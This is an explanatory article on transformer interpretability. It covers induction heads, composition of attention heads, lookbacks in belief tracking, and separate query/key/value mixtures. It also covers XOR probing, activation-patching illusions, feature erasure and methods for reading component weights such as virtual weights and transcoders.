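An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "Golden Gate" and later "Golden" again, the head makes "Gate" more likely to come next. To do so, it must attend from the second "Golden" to "Gate". A first-layer head can't find that position by its content, because the stream there doesn't yet contain information about the preceding token. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers, where an earlier head can write that information for a later head to read.

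1. In layer 1, a head at the first "Gate" attends to the previous token and writes the feature "the previous token was Golden".
2. In layer 2, the induction head's query at the second "Golden" reads "this token is Golden", and its key at the first "Gate" reads "the previous token was Golden". The QK circuit gives this pair a high score.
3. The OV circuit reads "this token is Gate" and writes a vector that raises the output score of "Gate".

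In the mathematics, let $P$ be the OV matrix of the first head. If this head attends only to the previous token, and we ignore the other heads, the stream at position $j$ after layer 1 is $x_j^0 + P x_{j-1}^0$. With $M$ again standing for the QK matrix, the second head's score contains the term

$$(x_i^0)^{\top} M P\, x_{j-1}^0,$$

which compares the current token with the token before the key position. It favours matching tokens if $MP$ roughly preserves the directions of their embeddings. The 2024 notes suggest choosing $M = P^{\top}$. If $P$ rotates the token features into another subspace, $P^{\top}P$ rotates them back, and the term becomes a dot product of two token embeddings.

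Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, so ordinary word statistics could not help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy. When there was no earlier copy, they attended to the first token of the text. The weights also fitted the account, since the matrices for matching and for copying both had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if they map tokens to themselves.

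### Composition through queries, keys and values

In this example, the first head affects the second through the second head's keys. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. An earlier head can also affect a later one through the later head's queries or values. The table shows the matrix product that connects the two heads in each case.

| Type | Matrix product | Position where the earlier head writes | What changes in the later head |
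|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | $P^{\top}M$ | The query position | Where it attends |
| K-composition | $MP$ | The key position | Where it attends |
| V-composition | $W_O W_V P$ | The key position | What it moves |

Q-composition can also form an induction head if the stream contains each token's position. An earlier head finds the first "Golden" and copies its position to the second "Golden". The later head's query then matches the position right after the first "Golden". This doesn't work with rotary encoding, which doesn't add positions to the stream.

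V-composition chains two movements of information, so two heads in successive layers that each attend to the previous token can together move information by two positions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this may be why they often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back. But in their small two-layer model, removing the contributions that passed through two heads in this way had little effect on the loss. K-composition was the main form of composition they found there, although they later corrected a software error in their diagram of these measurements.

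MLP layers can also write features for later queries, keys and values. A feature for a key or value must be present at the earlier position, so the model has to compute it without the text that comes after that position. A feature for a query can use all the text up to the query position.

### Universal keys

Suppose a story mentions that Carla filled a cup with coffee, and a question about the cup follows 300 words later. The model's computation at "coffee" can't use the question, which comes later, so the keys and values there have to be useful for many possible questions.

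The 2024 notes use the name universal keys for the scheme mentioned earlier, in which an MLP layer makes a huge number of feature combinations readable at once and a later query selects one of them. If each combination can involve up to about $\log d$ features, the number of combinations grows faster than any fixed power of the model's width. If the model instead prepared a separate feature for each combination likely to matter, the number of parameters would limit the number of combinations.

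Universal keys would matter most for combinations like XOR, because no query can rank positions by XOR unless an earlier layer has prepared the keys. With universal keys, the query could select any pair of features and attend to the positions where exactly one is present.

The argument assumes that few features are present at the earlier position. The information also has to fit through the head's narrow keys. Projecting the output of the earlier layer, with its 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, onto 128 random dimensions adds error to the reading of an AND. When two inputs are present, the typical error is about 0.09, small compared with the true value of 1. When ten are present, it is more than 0.5. A head could reduce the error by specialising its key matrix in certain combinations, but it would then lose some of the others.

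The query position must also produce the right read-off vector. A query matrix can only sum one vector per feature it reads, so selecting the vector for a particular pair of features may take a separate MLP layer. As with universal AND, the model has too few parameters to store a separate read-off vector for every combination.

The paper speculates that real transformers use universal keys, citing a probing experiment by Sam Marks in which the XORs of arbitrary pairs of features were linearly readable in a language model. That result suggests the stream may contain what universal keys require, but not that any head's queries use it. Nobody appears to have tested this in a trained model.

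### Lookbacks

Better evidence supports a simpler solution, in which the model stores labels next to information it might need later. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers, answers questions about what characters in short stories believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what Carla believes the cup contains.

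The model labels each character, object and drink by whether it came first or second of its kind. Prakash and colleagues call these labels ordering IDs. The model copies a label to two places. One copy is stored beside information that may be used later and serves as its address. The other is stored at the position where that information will be used and serves as a pointer. The QK circuit matches the pointer in the query with the address in the key, and the OV circuit then fetches the information stored beside the address, called the payload. The model answers the question using two of these processes, which Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks.

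| | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Address, at the token "coffee" | "second character" and "second object" | "second drink" |
| Pointer, at the last token of the prompt | "second character" and "second object" | "second drink" |
| Payload | "second drink" | the word "coffee" |
| When the payload reaches the last token | around layer 34 | layers 52 to 56 |

The payload of the binding lookback becomes the pointer of the answer lookback. This is Q-composition, so the answer lookback must happen in a later layer. In a lookback, the model copies the same label to both the token that attends and the token it attends to. The two-layer induction head above instead copies "Golden" only to the token after it and relies on the repeated "Golden" for its query.

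To test this account, Prakash and colleagues copied stream vectors from one run of the model into another. For the answer lookback, they used a second story in which Carla comes first and the drinks are new, so the correct answer is, say, "tea". They copied the last token's vector from the run on this story into the run on the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector already held the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. In these layers, the vector seems to hold "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

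To test the binding lookback, the researchers swapped the order of the two story sentences but kept the words the same. They then replaced each drink's vector in the original story with the vector of the same drink from the reordered story. This leaves the word unchanged but replaces its ordering labels. Between layers 33 and 38, replacing the vectors changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", as expected if the pointer still indicated "second" and the token "beer" now carried that label.

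A further experiment showed that the two copies must match. Some stories state whether one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues took a story where the character couldn't see and copied in vectors from a version where the character could. Replacing the vectors of the sentence about visibility between layers 10 and 23 changed the answer. Replacing those of the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. From layer 24 to 31, the answer changed only when they replaced both. This fits a lookback in which the sentence holds the address and the later tokens hold the pointer, since changing only one of them creates a mismatch. The payload's content is less certain, but early evidence suggests that it identifies the character being observed.

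These experiments show which tokens and layers hold the information, and the surprising "beer" answers are strong evidence for labels. But the experiments replaced vectors in the stream, not the queries, keys and values of particular heads, so the roles of the QK and OV circuits are partly inferred. The stories also follow a fixed template with two characters, although Prakash and colleagues report similar results in two other models and on another dataset.

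A lookback works only if the question refers to something the model has labelled, but the model doesn't need to have predicted the question. Lookbacks also don't require universal keys, because the token "coffee" needs to carry only a few labels, not every combination of the features present there.

### Separate inputs for queries, keys and values

In a standard transformer, a head computes its queries, keys and values from the same running sum, in which everything that earlier layers wrote has equal weight. Some newer designs give each of them its own mixture of earlier layers. In the design of Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *MUDDFormer*, the input for the queries of layer $\ell$ is

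$$x^{Q} = \sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} a_j^{Q}\, h_j,$$

where $h_0$ is the token embedding and $h_j$ is the output of layer $j$, including everything carried over from before. The keys, the values and the stream to which the block adds its output each have their own weights. A small network computes all the weights from the current state at each position.

Separate mixtures can remove interference. Suppose layer 3 leaves only "cat" in the stream, with the vector $(1, 0)$, and layer 4 adds "happy", with the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. Reading the latest state with the vector for "cat" gives 1.6, but reading the output of layer 3 gives 1. A head can take its values from the output of layer 3 while its keys still read "happy" from the latest state. Xiao and colleagues also point out that a head can move information from an early layer to another position without any layer first writing it back into the stream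 at the current position.

Their model with 2.8 billion parameters matched the perplexity of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion, while adding 0.23% to the parameters and 0.4% to the computation. The models they timed trained at 84–96% of the speed of ordinary ones. In a model with 405 million parameters, a single mixture shared by all four inputs reduced perplexity from 11.68 to 11.09, and separate mixtures reduced it to 10.83. The final version also had larger MLP layers towards the end, and its perplexity was 10.77. When Xiao and colleagues returned one input at a time to the ordinary sum in this version, perplexity rose to 10.89 for the queries, 10.90 for the keys and 11.05 for the values, so of the three, the values benefited most from their own mixture.

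Other designs separate the inputs in similar ways. *DeepCrossAttention* (2025) computes queries, keys and values from three independent mixtures. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) notes that an earlier method of passing first-layer values to later layers became unstable when researchers extended it to queries and keys. Its design normalises the mixtures to prevent this. But the model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) uses only the single-mixture version of MUDDFormer.

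Han, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *M3Former*, also split the stream's dimensions into groups, each with its own mixture. They trained several designs on the same data. The losses below are for models based on a transformer with about 700 million parameters.

| How a block reads earlier layers | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 2.275 |
| One mixture for all inputs (attention residuals) | 2.269 |
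| One mixture per group of dimensions | 2.253 |
| Separate mixtures for queries, keys, values and the stream (MUDDFormer) | 2.238 |
| Separate mixtures for each input and each group | 2.231 |

Most of the improvement came from separating the inputs. Xiao and colleagues estimated that MUDDFormer matches transformers trained with 1.8 to 2.4 times as much computation, but the results of Han and colleagues imply only 1.3 to 1.7 times for models of up to 700 million parameters. At 1.4 billion parameters, MUDDFormer's training failed until Han and colleagues added normalisation. In two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their MLP weights for each token, the finest mixtures reduced the loss by just 0.010 and 0.008.

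The learned weights show that the inputs read different layers. In the last block of a 24-layer model, the queries and keys drew on layers throughout the upper half. The values drew mostly on the third layer's output and the token embedding, with a weight of −0.15 on the latest state. When Han and colleagues forced the inputs of a single block to share their average mixture, the loss rose whichever block they changed, typically by 0.16.

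These designs keep the causal mask and the order of the layers, so a head still can't read later tokens or later layers. But the parts of a head no longer read the same vector. In that last block, a feature written halfway through the network could affect where a head attends but be almost missing from the input to its values.

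## Readable by a probe or used by the model

A feature can be in a form that some component could read even if no component of the model does. This may be true of the XORs that interpretability researcher Sam Marks found in a language model in January 2024.

### XORs of unrelated features

Another researcher had suggested that when a language model linearly represents two features, it often linearly represents their XOR too, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks found this implausible and set out to disprove it.

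Marks used 1,500 true and false statements about which country a city is in, together with their negations. Half of the statements and their negations began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Each text had three yes-or-no features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" has all three. Marks ran the texts through LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta with a 5,120-dimensional stream, and recorded the stream in layer 14 at the final full stop. Marks trained linear probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest.

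A probe can get 75% accuracy on an XOR without detecting it, because the OR of two features agrees with their XOR in three of the four cases. Marks's probes reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on every XOR, including the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which seems useless for predicting text. The result held when the names came at the end, and for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

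Marks also subtracted the average vector of the negated statements from the vector of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without negation. Linear probes could then no longer detect "not", but they could still read its XOR with each of the other two features. The XORs were much weaker than the features themselves. When Marks ranked directions by how much the vectors varied along them, "not" came first and "Alice" third, while their XOR was visible only from about the sixth direction onwards.

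Attempts to repeat the result gave less clear evidence. One commenter used "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features in a different model. Probes were over 90% accurate on each feature, but at most 75% accurate on the XOR. Another commenter reported that in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, probes exceeded 75% accuracy on the XOR only in the last layer of one training checkpoint. Readable XORs may therefore be common in short, uniform texts but not universal.

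### Why the result was surprising

Marks was doubtful partly because there are so many XORs. A set of $n$ features has about $2^n$ of them, counting those that combine more than two features. A commenter used a theorem by Jürgen Forster to show that a linear reader can separate them all only if the stream has at least about $2^{n/2}$ dimensions, assuming that every combination of features can occur. A stream with 5,120 dimensions can therefore support at most 24 features in this way. A model with thousands of features could still make the XORs of many pairs readable, but not all the XORs of more than two features.

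Readable XORs should also make probes unreliable on new kinds of text. Let features $a$ and $b$ take the values 1 and −1, and suppose the stream holds $a$ on one axis and the XOR, scaled by $s$, on another. If $b$ is absent from all the training texts, $a$ and the XOR always have the same sign. A probe trained to read $a$ weights each axis in proportion to its scale, so its output is $(1 + s^2)\,a$. When $b$ is present, the XOR changes sign and the output becomes $(1 - s^2)\,a$. With $s = 1$ this is always zero, so the probe does no better than chance.

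A truth probe that Marks trained only on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, though probes carried over less well from plain statements to negated ones. The probe may have worked on "Bob" statements because the XORs are faint. With $s = 0.5$, the size of the probe's reading falls only from 1.25 to 0.75, and its answer stays correct.

### Where the XORs could come from

Marks thought the most likely explanation was that probes add up many weak signals. A model would benefit from computing the AND of "first name is Michael" and "last name is Jordan", but not the AND of "Alice" and "not". It may still compute many useful features that correlate slightly with the second AND, even after accounting for their correlation with each input. A probe could combine these features into an accurate reading of the AND, and so of the XOR.

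Another proposal is that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Suppose two heads copy "Alice" to the full stop, writing it along different axes, and the first head also attends to "not". When "not" is present, it takes some of that head's attention, and the head's copy of "Alice" falls from 1 to 0.8. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two copies and $b$ is the value of "not", then $a_2 - a_1$ is 0.2 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The XOR is therefore exactly

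$$a_2 + b - 10\,(a_2 - a_1).$$

A probe can read the XOR even if no component is dedicated to computing it. The read-off vector has a length of about 13, so it magnifies noise considerably, but the probe can still succeed if the noise is small.

Some XORs are clearly useful. The truth of a statement about which country a city is in depends on the XOR of whether the statement contains "not" and whether the city is in the country named, so a model that judges negated statements needs something like this XOR. One commenter suggested that early layers compute many combinations in case a later layer needs them. If so, the XORs should be weaker in models trained to be sparse or compact.

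Readable XORs can also be a by-product of computing ANDs. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks with 1,000 neurons to make the AND of any two of 100 inputs readable, with three inputs present at a time. Unlike the sparse construction for universal AND, the trained networks connected every neuron to every input. Each weight took one of two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, apparently at random, so for any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their pair of weights. With a bias of 0.05 and the other inputs ignored, the groups' outputs are as follows.

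| Inputs present | Both weights positive (A) | Only the weight on 1 positive (B) | Only the weight on 2 positive (C) | Both weights negative (D) | AND: $4(A + D - B - C)$ | XOR: $\tfrac{20}{3}(B + C - 2D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The training didn't require XORs, but the same neurons make them readable, along with every other yes-or-no function of two inputs. Newgas also notes that reading the XOR requires larger weights than reading one input. For the values in the table, with three quarters of the weights positive, the read-off vector is about 2.5 times as long. Training usually penalises a probe for large weights, so where $a$ and the XOR agree, the probe mostly learns $a$. This is a second reason probes can work on new texts.

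### Random layers and the shuffled model

Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem on random weights could explain Marks's result. If a wide random layer makes every pairwise AND readable, then XORs would be readable in any model, whether or not the model uses them.

However, Marks had tested a version of LLaMA with the numbers randomly shuffled within each weight matrix, which keeps their overall statistics but destroys what the model learned. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in this model, because each word still has the same embedding wherever it occurs. They could no longer detect truth, and on the XOR of "Alice" and "not" they did no better than the 75% baseline.

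The theorem and the experiment can both be right, because they concern different situations. The theorem shows that a good read-off vector exists for the neurons of a wide layer when few inputs are present. Marks's probes read the residual stream, where the neurons' outputs are mixed with everything else, and the vector had to be learned from about 2,400 examples in 5,120 dimensions.

The strength of the features may matter more. In a shuffled model, no head has learned to bring "Alice" and "not" to the full stop, so both features are probably weak there. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input varies randomly with a typical size of 1, and each feature adds 0.1. Each feature alone raises the neuron's average output by about 0.05, but the two together raise it by only 0.004 more than the sum of their separate effects. The AND is readable only because of this excess. The excess is proportional to the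 square of the features' strength, so weak features can be easy to read while their XOR is too faint to detect above the noise.

A commenter's experiment fits this account. Passing lists of 1s and −1s through ten random MLP layers made XORs readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. A researcher could settle the matter by probing the neurons of a shuffled model directly, with many more examples, while gradually strengthening the two features. If accuracy rose above 75%, that would show the theorem applies to real activations when the features are strong enough. But random weights alone can't explain the nearly perfect XORs in the trained LLaMA, because the shuffled model also had random weights and didn't produce them.

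### A patch that activates an unused pathway

Since a probe can't show that a model uses a feature, researchers often intervene instead. The method that Prakash and colleagues used to study lookbacks, copying activations from one run into another, is called activation patching. A researcher can also patch along a single direction. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activations in two runs and $v$ is a vector of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

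$$x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v.$$

This replaces the reading along $v$ and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change a model's behaviour in the expected way even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. We can see why in two dimensions. Suppose the horizontal coordinate is 1 in run A and −1 in run B, so it varies with the concept, but no later component reads it. Suppose also that the vertical coordinate is 0 in both runs, but later components would respond if it changed. Makelov and colleagues call the horizontal direction disconnected and the vertical one dormant.

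| Direction patched | Run B after the patch | What later components read |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Horizontal | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Vertical | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal, (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole plane | (1, 0) | 0 |

The readings along the diagonal in the two runs are 0.71 and −0.71. The patch adds their difference, 1.41, times the vector $(0.71, 0.71)$, which moves the activation from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The readings differ because of the horizontal coordinate, but the patch has its effect through the vertical one. The model itself never produces $(0, 1)$.

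Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the "John and Mary" sentences. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name came first or second, and the queries of "name mover" heads in later layers use this to attend to the other name. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find the direction in this neuron space that best changed the answer when patched, and did the same for the residual stream after layer 8.

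| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

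The lead is the difference between the two names' output scores, so a reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, even though that part has no effect on its own. Removing the disconnected part of the stream direction reduces its effect only a little.

"Disconnected" was harder to define for the residual stream because the query matrices of all later heads together read all its dimensions. Makelov and colleagues therefore considered only three name mover heads, whose queries together read 192 of the 768 dimensions. A random direction would keep about half its length when projected onto those 192 dimensions, but the stream direction kept 91%.

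Misleading directions may be common. Whenever two components communicate through the stream, an MLP layer between them can probably read the signal and could write to the same direction, even if it normally doesn't. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the layer has learned. They also found patches in MLP layers of GPT-2 XL that changed which city the model gave for the Eiffel Tower, and these patches also stopped working without their disconnected part. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

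### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term. They argue that a genuine representation can also lie partly in a null space, because nothing keeps activations from real inputs out of it. Removing the disconnected part might therefore weaken a patch along a genuine direction too.

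Wu and colleagues' main example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used. It turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. The third coordinate carries the signal, and patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5, as it should. But the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ has a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. They calculate that patching with only the remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives 1.8, so the test rejects a direction that everyone considers genuine.

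This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Patching along a direction uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but rescaling removes it. This doesn't show that the test works in this network, because the misleading direction $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ also passes after rescaling. The output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, so removing the disconnected part of any direction that affects the output leaves that one direction. The example therefore can't settle the dispute, though the general point about null spaces still holds.

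Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A reduced lead can mean very little, since a fall in the model's preference from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such an effect still matters because several components usually share a signal, and three like this one would together change the answer.

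The two groups agree on where the position signal is. Wu and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that changed about 70% of the answers. They traced most of the signal to that layer's attention heads, though patching any single head changed none of the answers. The random-weight result seems decisive for the MLP layer, because if a suitable direction exists whatever the layer's weights are, finding one isn't evidence that the trained layer carries the signal.

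More fundamentally, whether a direction counts as genuine or misleading depends on where one draws the boundaries between components. Makelov and colleagues show that in the small network, rotating the hidden coordinates makes the genuine and misleading directions appear to swap roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which they consider unnatural because heads and MLP layers seem to do different things.

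### Three tests

These cases suggest testing separately whether a feature is readable, read and used.

| Test | What has to be true | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Some linear reading recovers the feature | Train a probe |
| Read | A component's own weights respond to the feature | Apply the component's matrix to the change that the feature makes in the stream |
| Used | Changing the feature within its normal range changes what the component or the model does | Erase or change the feature, in the whole stream or at one component's input |

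Testing whether a probe can read a feature requires controls. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a powerful probe may recover a property from surface patterns or by memorising examples. One control is to give each word a random label and check whether the probe learns those labels equally well.

For the second test, let $\Delta$ be the average change in the stream when the feature is present and everything else stays the same. A component with input matrix $W$ reads the feature if $W\Delta$ is large compared with the variation from other features. A nonzero $W\Delta$ isn't enough, because an MLP layer can usually read every direction to some degree, and so can the heads of GPT-2's later layers taken together. A feature can also be read without being used, for example when a key matrix reads a feature that every position has.

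Marks's experiments show that a probe can read XORs. Marks used "linearly represented" in this sense, but would normally reserve the term for features that the model uses. If XORs come from random weights, interference or correlated features, they can fail the other two tests. If the model computes them in case it needs them later, some components must read and use at least some of them, as heads would with universal keys.

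In the patching dispute, Makelov and colleagues require the part of a direction that varies with the concept to be the same part that later components read. Wu and colleagues judge a direction mainly by how often patching it gives the predicted answer. This test measures an effect on behaviour but doesn't guarantee that the patch keeps the activation within its normal range.

### Erasing a feature

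Another way to test whether a model uses a feature is to erase it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who found a feature's direction with a linear probe, removed it from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. For a read-off vector $r$ of length 1, the erased activation is

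$$x - (r \cdot x)\,r.$$

The result can be misleading when feature vectors overlap. In the example from Garg and colleagues, "cat" has the vector $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has $(0.6, 0.8)$. The read-off vector for "cat", rescaled to length 1, is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Erasing it leaves "happy" unchanged but turns the vector for "cat" into $(0.36, 0.48)$, which is 0.6 times the vector for "happy". Later components then read every ordinary cat as somewhat happy. If the model's behaviour changes, this false "happy" may be the cause.

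Erasing a feature can also have no effect even when the model normally uses it, because the model may store a second copy or have backup heads that take over. This may have happened with nesting depth in the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues.

XORs would be good candidates for erasure. In the example with two copies of "Alice", erasing the XOR's read-off direction makes the XOR unreadable but shifts the vectors for "Alice" and "not" by only about 0.07. If the predictions stayed the same, that would suggest the model doesn't use the XOR in those texts. Nobody appears to have done this experiment.

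Changing the input of a single component can show whether that component uses a feature, whereas erasing a direction from the residual stream affects every later component and so can't show which one used the feature. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues changed only the keys of certain heads. The model's answer changed, which showed that the QK circuits of those heads used the features.

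A probe's direction may combine features the model uses with features it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features and ranked them twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The features that mattered only to the probe mainly affected the probe's reading.

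A feature may also be readable in different layers from those where it has an effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied a vision-language direction in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. A probe that used only the value along this direction worked throughout layers 0 to 15 and was 100% accurate at layer 5. Intervening along the direction also had its largest effect at layer 5, but the probe's accuracy wasn't enough to identify that layer. In part of another model, BAGEL, probes worked only in certain layers, and intervening along a single direction had no effect.

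## Finding out what a component in a trained model reads

A component's weights determine what it can read, so the most direct method is to examine them. But superposition makes the weights hard to interpret, so researchers also change one of the component's inputs, split its matrices into smaller pieces, or train a simpler model to approximate it.

### Reading the weights directly

The singular value decomposition lists the directions that a matrix reads, strongest first. It writes the matrix as

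$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, l_k r_k^{\top},$$

where all the vectors have length 1, the $r_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $l_k$. If $W$ is a head's OV matrix, the head reads along $r_k$, multiplies the reading by $\sigma_k$ and writes the result along $l_k$. If $W$ is a QK matrix, $l_k$ is a direction at the query position and $r_k$ is its partner at the key position. A head of size 128 has at most 128 such pairs.

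But read-off vectors don't have to be at right angles. Suppose a head copies the features "cat" and "happy", reads them with the vectors $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ from the earlier example, and writes them along two perpendicular vectors. The strongest singular vector is then $(0.45, -0.89)$, along the difference between the two read-off vectors. It gives 0.45 for a cat, −0.45 for something happy and 0 for a happy cat, although the head copies both features. Singular vectors therefore show which subspace a head reads, but not necessarily which features.

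A researcher who already has feature vectors, for example from a sparse autoencoder, can multiply them by a reading matrix instead. If one component writes feature $a$ along $u_a$ and a later one reads with $r_b$, the product $r_b \cdot u_a$, called a virtual weight, is the direct effect of the first component on the second. Calculating it requires no text, and it is the same in every context.

Looking at the largest virtual weights sometimes works well. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a feature for Chinese text whose largest virtual weights lead to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But virtual weights can also be large without reflecting a meaningful connection.

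### Interference weights

When features share dimensions, almost every pair has some virtual weight, whether or not the connection is useful. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the useless or harmful connections interference weights. With a million features written and a million read along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, there are a trillion virtual weights. Their typical size is 0.016, and the largest is about 0.11. More than a billion exceed 0.05 by chance, so a real connection of 0.05 could not be distinguished from them by size alone.

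Olah and his co-authors at Anthropic returned to the toy models of superposition, which compress a list of features and then recover it. Each model's virtual weights form the matrix $W^{\top}W$. The useful weights connect each feature to itself, and the others are interference. The researchers trained two models with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

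In this model, one could discard the small weights. Olah and colleagues then trained networks to reproduce a random pattern of connections between 128 features, using 16 dimensions. In these networks, the useful weights and the interference overlapped in size, as they seem to in language models.

The note offers two main definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the weight that a larger model without superposition would have. The other depends on whether removing the weight increases the model's loss. Applying either definition takes a lot of compute, because ten million features have 100 trillion virtual weights between them. The note describes its results as very preliminary.

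Turner and colleagues applied the second definition to a trained language model with one layer, a 256-dimensional stream and 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, output scores and 4,096 features that stand in for the MLP neurons. They measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For samples of the weights, they also measured helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when a weight is removed.

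To finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model must predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make its predictions worse. The weight has little effect because other contributions outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top of the list and "E" rose to second place.

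A large weight can be misleading even when its input is always present. One MLP feature in this model responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, so a researcher who looked only at the largest weights would conclude that it reads positions. The attention heads also supply position information to the feature, which almost exactly cancels the effect of those inputs. The feature is activated by information that the heads bring from code such as "public". This information is enough to activate it only at a line break, because the direct weights from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative.

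Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, 48% of the weights were helpful on average, which suggests that the expanded model has far more helpful weights than the original has parameters. Most help very little, and Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. Those weights are hard to find, since estimating helpfulness for a sample of weights took a billion tokens of text even in this tiny model.

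### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer. It reads the same stream vector as the layer and predicts the layer's output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_k \phi(e_k \cdot x + b_k)\, d_k + b.$$

A penalty keeps most of the terms at zero on any given token. Each encoder vector $e_k$ then estimates something the layer reads, and $d_k$ is what the layer writes in response. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so it describes what the stream contains rather than what the MLP layer responds to. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the stream at one layer but contributes to the outputs of several MLP layers, so one feature can represent a computation that the model spreads over many layers.

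Transcoders don't model attention because they work on one position at a time, while a head's output also depends on other positions. Researchers who trace a prediction with transcoders can follow information through the model's own heads, but the transcoders don't show what those heads read.

A transcoder that imitates an MLP layer well may also work differently from it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders of different sizes on a small four-layer language model. In transcoders with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a version with about 32,000, because the larger transcoders had split them into narrower features. How finely an MLP layer seems to divide its input therefore depends partly on the transcoder size the researcher chooses.

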